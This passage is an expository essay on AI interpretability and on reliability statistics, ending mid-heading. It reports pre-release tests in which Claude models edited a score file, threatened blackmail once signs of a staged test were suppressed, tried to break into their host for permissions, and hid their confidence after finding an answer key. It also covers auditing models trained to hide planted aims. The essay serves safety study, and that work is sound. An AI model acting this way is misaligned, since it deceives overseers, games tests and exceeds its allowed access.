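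The most effective tools used other language models to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation, which requires neither its weights nor its training data. The team that could only ask questions failed, but an automated agent can try far more kinds of question than a small team can. A behaviour such as opposing AI regulation also shows up in ordinary answers once someone raises the subject. The aim of pleasing reward models is more abstract, and to find it, an auditor has to notice what adding chocolate to a recipe has in common with other odd habits.

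Together, the two experiments provide little evidence that looking inside a model is the best way to find a hidden aim. Interpretability tools contributed to some successes, but clever questioning or a search of the training data could often achieve the same result. The case for examining the weights would be strongest when a behaviour depends on a rare trigger, because questioning would probably miss it.

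### Whether planted rules resemble natural ones

Sheshadri and colleagues found that how a behaviour was planted strongly affected how hard it was to find. Models that learned it from artificial documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations, and stronger training against confessing made auditing harder still. An auditor's success rate therefore depends partly on how the researchers built the test, so we can't treat it as the chance of finding an aim in an ordinary model.

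Planted rules may be easier to find than rules learned in ordinary training. Researchers usually choose a rule they can state in a sentence and train it in briefly with narrow data, which may leave an unusually clear trace in the weights. Auditors also know there is something to find. All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour, so success on them doesn't show how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a normal model.

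In other ways, planted rules may be harder to find than unplanned ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to disclose the planted rules, whereas a model that picks up a bad habit by accident may describe it when asked. An unplanned aim may also affect thousands of ordinary conversations, and so show up more often than one that researchers designed to be subtle.

Researchers could measure the difference by planting the same behaviour at different stages of a model's training, from the beginning to the last few steps, and comparing how easily auditors find it. They could also include unaltered models and count false alarms. The results would show which features of the experimental design make auditing look easier than it is, although neither change would reproduce natural training exactly.

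For arithmetic, we can already compare a small network with a model that learned from ordinary text. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model reuses its machinery for adding ordinary decimal numbers, and it does the same for weekdays and hours. When asked for the time four hours after 18:00, it relied on neurons whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps. The experiments on clocks had led researchers to look for such repeating waves, but they suggested that the model would use waves that repeat every 12 months for questions about months. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that reusing a general addition circuit is a reason to trust the model on sums it hasn't seen, provided that it keeps using the circuit.

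## What has been recovered from large trained networks

Researchers who study a commercial language model have no known correct explanation to check theirs against, but they can measure how much of the model their explanation covers. They can count the parts they can describe, or they can run only those parts and see how well the model still predicts text. An explanation can do very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

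### Dictionaries with millions of features

Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model, and found more than 30 million features, according to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Features found this way include one for hedging or hesitating and one for music genres that express discontent. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, so the feature affects what the model writes. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and 30 million is only 3% of a billion.

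To test how well an autoencoder's features can replace the activations they came from, researchers run the model with one layer's activations swapped for the autoencoder's version of them. A count of features doesn't measure this. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that using one autoencoder at one layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following a computation from layer to layer requires several autoencoders, which may worsen its predictions further.

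Bushnaq thinks many people missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. A model's *loss* measures how far off its predictions are, and it gets harder to reduce as the model improves. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. An autoencoder might miss nine-tenths of a model's features and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In March 2025 the team reported that a simple probe on the model's ordinary activations performed almost perfectly, even on kinds of messages that weren't in the probe's training data. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature did much worse. A probe using about twenty features fit the training data but did clearly worse than the simple probe on new kinds of messages. The team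 then gave this line of research a lower priority, as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott recount in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025).

The comparison favours probes because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders might still help find things nobody thought to look for. But the result showed that the autoencoder's features had lost information that the original activations contained.

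In December 2025 the same team announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, whose first-named author, Neel Nanda, had led the work on clock arithmetic. The team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now tries to solve specific problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, using experiments to check its progress.

### Tracing one answer

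A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing this, one prompt at a time, and applied it to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method works roughly like this:

1. Train about 30 million features to do the work of the model's neurons. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to any later one. The model with features in place of neurons is called the *replacement model*.
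2. Run the original model on a prompt, and copy its attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the earlier ones.
3. Wherever the features' output differs from the neurons' output, add the difference as a correction. The replacement model now gives exactly the original's answer to this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, and keep only the strongest contributions. The resulting diagram is an *attribution graph*.

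For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to activate features for "say Austin". Researchers tested this by switching off the Texas features and switching on features for California, and the output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the output depended partly on a simple association between the two cities.

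The corrections in step 3 are the unexplained part of the graph. If a layer's neurons contribute 10 to some later quantity and the features contribute only 8, the graph has an *error node* that contributes the missing 2, and we don't know what it stands for. Anthropic also tested the features without corrections in a smaller research model with 18 layers. The best replacement model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

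*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these graphs show only a fraction of what the model computed. Because the method copies the attention pattern, it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours.

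The graphs also let the researchers compare a model's calculations with its own account of them. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum and another computed its last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. Fortune (2025) reports that the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation when, according to Josh Batson, one of the researchers, Anthropic's tools showed "no evidence at all of this having occurred". This lack of evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Dallas experiment, because the tools miss much of what the model computes.

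### Reading words from the middle of a model

In 2026 Anthropic published the *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method reads only what a model could put into words, rather than tracing every step of its computation. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers for each token. After the last layer, the model converts this list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The Jacobian lens converts the list from a middle layer into words.

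To build it, researchers calculate how much a tiny change to each number at that layer would change the numbers after the last layer, both for the same token and for later ones. They average the results over 1,000 texts, which gives one table, J, for each layer. To read a list of numbers h from that layer, they multiply it by J, rescale the result, and apply W, the table the model itself uses to turn its last layer into scores:

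scores = W × rescale(J × h)

The readout consists of the tokens with the highest scores. Averaging removes associations that hold only in particular contexts. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, the idea of an enemy makes the word "France" more likely in a text about Britain in the Napoleonic Wars, but that link disappears when we average over many unrelated texts.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports tests of whether these patterns affect the model's answers. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the readout although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. A single edit, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", changed its answers about the country's capital,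 language, continent and currency.

These swaps are better evidence than a match found with a flexible alignment map, which Sutter and colleagues showed can fit almost any algorithm to any network. The Jacobian lens comes from averages over the model's own calculations, and nobody trained it to make the swaps work.

The swaps also showed a limit of the method. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, Claude identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Claude must also have stored the information that the text was Spanish somewhere the edit didn't reach.

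According to Anthropic, the patterns found with the lens cover a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. The patterns are therefore important for reasoning, while most of the model's ordinary work with language happens outside them.

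The basic form of the lens also can't read out a concept that takes several tokens to express, because each pattern corresponds to a single token. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readouts are mostly noise. The paper describes the lens as capturing the underlying structure only approximately.

### Using internal evidence before a release

AI companies have begun to use such methods when they test new models. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, but it instead edited the file that held the score. As it wrote the false numbers, "manipulation" appeared in the Jacobian lens readout. The edit was visible without the lens, so the readout mainly helped to rule out an innocent mistake.

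Internal evidence is more useful when a model behaves well. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never blackmailed the executive, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on signs that the situation was staged. Suppressing patterns can also disrupt a model in other ways, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the model would blackmail someone in a real situation.

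Astral Codex Ten discusses the *system card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. A system card is a developer's description of a model and the tests run on it. A probe detected internal signs that the model recognised tests as tests between 8% and 17% of the time. Suppressing these signs modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, such as following harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or attempts to gain power. As Astral Codex Ten points out, we can't tell whether the suppression removed 1% of the model's recognition of tests or all of it.

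Another experiment shows that knowing what a feature responds to isn't enough to predict how it affects a model's behavior. Mythos Preview sometimes tried to break into the computer it was running on to get more permissions. Sparse autoencoders showed that features for security risks and unsafe code were active at these moments. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been helping to stop it from taking risky actions.

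The system card also reports results from *activation verbalizers*, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in plain English. In one test, Mythos Preview came across the answer key by accident. The verbalizer's output described a plan to give the right answer but express little confidence in it, because too much confidence would "look suspicious". The model then did this. However, a verbalizer is also a network that nobody can explain, and some of its descriptions may be guesses. Researchers can measure how often it is wrong only in cases where they already know the truth, such as models with planted aims.

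### Were neurons readable all along?

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs both replace a network's neurons with other units, because researchers had concluded that most neurons were too muddled to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was wrong. Cammarata helped find some of the muddled neurons and works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools.

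The early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They assumed that the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no published circuit in which a feature is stored this way and later recovered.

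Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1 with design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a new version of the same size trained on the same images. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, he found that smaller networks had neurons for broader categories. For example, a small network had a single neuron for cars, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If superposition were what made neurons hard to interpret, the smaller networks should instead have had to combine more unrelated things in each neuron.

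He thinks most neurons that still look muddled developed through what he calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

Older studies of language models found very few interpretable neurons. In a small model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. With newer tools, he and his colleagues did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and they counted these two sides, or *poles*, separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two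 related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. The neuron seems to cover fewer topics if we ignore the weak responses. The tool also sometimes produced errors. It listed several unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata warns against treating the score as precise.

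Cammarata's account of InceptionV1 is open to challenge. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found detectors for curves that no single neuron represented. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts, as we would expect if the network had stored overlapping features. But even if Cammarata is wrong about InceptionV1, he could still be right that neurons in modern models are much easier to interpret than people thought.

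### Testing the claim

In November, Goodfire published a technical study of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether a few strong activations account for most of a neuron's effect, whether each neuron has only a few functions, and whether a short description is enough to predict what it does.

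For the first test, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero for each token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that loss is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, a model trained with a little over half the compute would have a similar increase in loss, since 1.029^20 is about 1.8. This is far less damage than Bushnaq reported for autoencoders, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the remaining neurons kept their exact activations, whereas an autoencoder has to reconstruct them.

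AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A language model given only the description could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This makes it less likely that a description merely fits the examples the agent saw when writing it.

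An accuracy of 95% is less impressive when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose one passage in 1,000 activates the neuron, and the language model misclassifies 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but wrongly pick out 4,995 others, so only about 2% of its selections would be right.

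In the hardest test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron with its description. They removed the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in the activations predicted from its description wherever the neuron had been strongly active. This undid 73% of the reversible damage. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their descriptions work best for strong activations.

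Later that month, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran the first of these tests on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons a model has to keep for each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose twentyfold. The same happened in all four families of models without experts.

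| Family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's 7.8% also depends partly on which neurons were counted. Each layer of its model has a shared expert that is always on, and the test left this expert unchanged. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them. This is still a small share, so inneratom-ai's test supports the claim that most activations matter little. It also shows that a full account of a single token in a large model would have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons.

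### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

MIT Technology Review asked other researchers about Cammarata's essay, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

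Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons whose job we can name, while Hilton's 0.01% is how much of the model's working we can account for. The two-neuron XOR network shows how these measures can differ so much. Its neuron h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 is active only when both are. If we change the output from h1 − 2×h2 to h1 − h2, both neurons do exactly what they did before, but the output is now 1 whenever at least one input is on. We can name the job of every neuron in both networks, but those names don't tell us which network computes which function.

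The names leave out much more in a large model. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with about 15,000 weights, too many for a dozen-word description to determine. Most of that detail may not matter, but small unexplained remainders were enough to ruin the guarantees in some of Gross and colleagues' proofs, even for tiny networks. Names for neurons also don't explain attention, which moves information between tokens.

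ARC applies an unusually strict standard and has only partly explained even a network with 432 weights, so Hilton's tiny figure for a model with trillions of weights isn't surprising. A much less strict standard is enough for someone who wants to know which neurons respond to a topic.

Researchers could connect the two measures by replacing all of a model's neurons with their descriptions at once, instead of one at a time, and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. Errors that hardly matter in one neuron could become serious when hundreds of thousands of neurons have them and each layer passes its errors to the next. If the model still worked well, the descriptions would account for a large part of its behaviour, and Hilton's figure would be hard to defend.

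We also don't know how well the results apply to the strongest commercial models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that their designs are not public, though it seems reasonable to expect at least some of the work to carry over.

Goodfire has a financial interest in the answer, because it sells the ability to understand models. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company, which Anthropic had backed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would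 assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. These ties are a good reason to want outsiders to repeat the measurements, though they don't make the measurements wrong. As an outside check, inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure next.

### Can people learn what a network has learned?

Even a correct explanation might be too unfamiliar for people to use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

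The researchers compared AlphaZero's activations along the lines of play it preferred with those along lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for directions in the activations that separated the two, and treated each as a possible concept. They then dropped concepts already common in human games. They also dropped any that they couldn't teach to a weaker version of the network by showing it examples, and this teaching test removed most of the candidates.

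Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve chess puzzles that illustrated some of the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, although some improved much more than others.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice or from easier puzzles. It also covered only a few of the concepts AlphaZero had learned, and the researchers had chosen ones that could be taught. Still, it suggests that people can learn at least some things from a network that they didn't already know.

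The grandmasters learned from examples, without a written rule, which is enough for playing better chess. Learning this way would be less useful to a safety inspector, who needs to know when a network will depart from its usual behaviour. Someone who has learned a pattern from examples may not be able to say when it stops applying.

### How far it could go

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. He compared this to an MRI scan that would detect a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried most that AI would advance too fast for interpretability to catch up.

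Hendrycks and Hiscott took the opposite view in an essay published a month later. They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce an advanced model's terabytes of weights to an explanation short enough for a person to work with. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

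Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on a decade of work on interpreting neural networks as "roughly nonexistent", and they cite examples from the field's record. In 2021, researchers found sentences that seemed to show what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of texts. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. The parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

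That description looks too harsh now. By 2026 Anthropic was using internal evidence to examine models before release, and the swap experiments show that some of what researchers read from a model affects its answers. The objection about length has also become weaker, because AI agents can write and test millions of separate descriptions without anyone having to keep them all in mind. The objection about unusual cases is still strong, because Goodfire's descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active, and the Jacobian lens misses most of a model's activity.

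Other developments support Hendrycks and Hiscott. DeepMind's team gave up on ambitious reverse-engineering within the year. Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended *representation engineering*, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits. The Jacobian lens and the probes that outperformed sparse autoencoders do something similar. Hendrycks helped to develop representation engineering, so he too has a stake in the argument.

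Amodei has until 2035 to win his bet, but Anthropic's goal for 2027 looks difficult. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff scrambled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, as The Information reports, and its leaders turned to Goodfire for talks. A reliable scan would have warned them. The goal is also hard to check, since nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. The nearest substitute would be to publish a scan's results when a model is released, wait a year, and count how many of the problems users ran into were in those results.

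## What a record of testing can show about rare failures

When nobody can read a system's rules or prove enough about them, we can still run the system many times and count its failures. Surgeons, drug companies and aircraft engineers have long relied on such records, and the same statistics apply to neural networks.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes N tests without a single failure. Either it fails very rarely or it was lucky. Let p be its true failure rate, and assume for now that the tests are independent of each other and resemble the system's later use. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)^N. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

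(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/N, which is called the *rule of three*. After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. A system with a failure rate above the bound would have failed at least once in more than 95% of test series of that length.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read about operations with no complications or who haven't yet had a disaster. A surgeon with 100 perfect operations may still have a complication rate of 3%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

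A single failure raises the bound only from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and using 99% confidence instead of 95%, with no failures, raises it to 4.6/N. By contrast, each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many tests.

The bound is also a poor best guess of the failure rate. Suppose 100 patients have had a new operation and none has died, while an older operation kills 2% of patients. If we treated the bound of 3% as the new operation's death rate, we would stay with the old one. But an operation with a 2% death rate would cause no deaths in 100 patients only 13% of the time, so the record favours the new one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that bounds chosen out of caution can later lead to bad decisions like this one. It recommends using everything we know beforehand, partly because the standard ways of representing ignorance give different answers.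 After 100 operations without a death, one gives an expected death rate of about 1 in 100 and another about 1 in 200.

### Small rates and many tasks

A system that fails once in a million tasks will fail about 1,000 times in a billion tasks. To show that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million, we would need three million tests without a failure. A developer who has run 1,000 tests without a failure has only shown that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, which would allow up to three million failures in a billion tasks.

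The chance of failure also grows with the length of a task. If each step independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An agent that makes a fatal error on average once in 1,000 steps completes a 1,000-step task only about 37% of the time.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord analysed how AI agents of the time performed on software and research tasks, using results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He found that their success fell with task length roughly as it would if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. On this model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and it will reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. People's success fell more slowly with length, perhaps because they are better at catching their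 own mistakes.

A good fit to this curve doesn't prove that the steps are independent. An agent can repair an error it notices, which makes long tasks safer than the formula predicts, but building on an error makes further errors more likely.

The assumption that tasks fail independently is also doubtful. The rule of three depends on it, though the average of 1,000 failures in a billion tasks does not. Suppose a developer's 1,000 tests consist of ten questions, each in 100 wordings. If failures depend on the question, not the wording, the developer has in effect run only ten tests, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 0.3%. Deployed copies of a model all have the same weights, so whatever makes one copy fail may make thousands fail at around the same time.

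### A million years of testing

The usual requirement for the most critical systems on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights.

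| Copies under test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also too few to estimate the rate well, so a proper test would take even longer. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, recommends statistical testing while stating that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability at this level.

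Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, a twelvefold increase in testing time raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Any repair may also introduce a new fault, which only more testing would reveal.

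Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each version is wrong on one input in a million. If their errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. With one input per second, the chance of a wrong vote during an hour is about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence it could be as high as one in 100.

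In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one team's program fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too. Language models may also share failures when one checks another's work, especially if both have learned from similar text.

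Testing the assumption that versions fail independently is as impractical as the testing it was supposed to replace. Suppose each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, which is hundreds of times as often as independence predicts. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures.

### What knowledge of the design adds

Suppose all we know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer who starts out with a particular kind of complete ignorance, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

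t / (t + s)

The system therefore has an even chance of running without a failure for as long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will last another million is about 0.1%. This observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds of a billion more.

An observer with good reasons to trust the design can start with more confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if we want even odds of a million hours without failure and can test for only 1,000, we must essentially have believed in those odds before the test began. Almost all of the confidence has to come from sources other than the test, so they examine what those sources could be.

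One source of evidence about a program's reliability is the track record of the people and methods that produced it. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still one chance in twelve that the next program will miss its target. This estimate also assumes that the new program is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

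Bridge engineers can add a safety margin because a bridge that carries forty tonnes will also carry twenty. Software has no comparable measure of stress, since it fails on particular combinations of inputs, which need not be extreme. A proof can show more than testing can, but only if the formal description of the program and its surroundings is correct.

We have even less of this knowledge about neural networks, since nobody designed their rules. But partial knowledge of a network could still make testing much more productive. Suppose we could prove that a network is safe on inputs that make up 99% of its use. We could then run all N tests on the remaining 1%. If none failed, the upper bound on the overall failure rate would be 0.01 × 3/N, a hundredth of what the same tests would give without the proof.

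Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is right. They also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on what anyone can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

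Their 1993 paper suggests designing systems so that nobody has to rely on such low failure rates from software. British nuclear power guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 uses, so a plant that needed more protection also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars depend on neural networks that nobody can fully explain, and the cars now have a long driving record. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), written for the research institute RAND Corporation, includes this calculation and some harder ones.

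| What the fleet has to show | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it matches human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish how safe their cars were by test driving them before release.

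By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That rate works out to about 180 crashes. The random error in a count of that size is about 7%, so chance can't explain a difference this large.

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a significant result on deaths. Its total mileage is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's easiest case, but that case requires no deaths. With one death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Waymo also doesn't report deaths separately. It counts them with serious injuries, and reports a 95% reduction in crashes of either kind, from about 58 to three. The national death rate is also only a rough standard for these cars, because it includes motorways and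 motorcycles.

Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions about injuries. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate of police-reportable crashes was 4% higher than for human drivers.

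Much of the work was deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to report even a scrape on the underside of a car, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' cars were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have told the police. It could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish how far their cars have driven.

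Nobody needed to understand the networks to get these results, because injury crashes are common enough to count and hard to miss. The count includes crashes that other people cause, so it doesn't show why crashes happen. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed reports of 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

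The record covers ordinary streets in five areas with little snow, so we can't use it to judge how the cars would do in a blizzard. Waymo leaves out motorways because it has driven too few miles on them. The company also combines the miles from all its software releases, so the overall record could look good even if a new release were bad.

If a software release raised Waymo's injury crash rate back to the human level, we would expect about 19 injury crashes in the next five million miles instead of three. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so the change would show up quickly. A release that only made deaths more likely could go unnoticed for hundreds of millions of miles.

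The fleet also built up this record after its release, by carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could have had it beforehand, and the public bore any risk while the record accumulated.

### Why a clean record means less for language models

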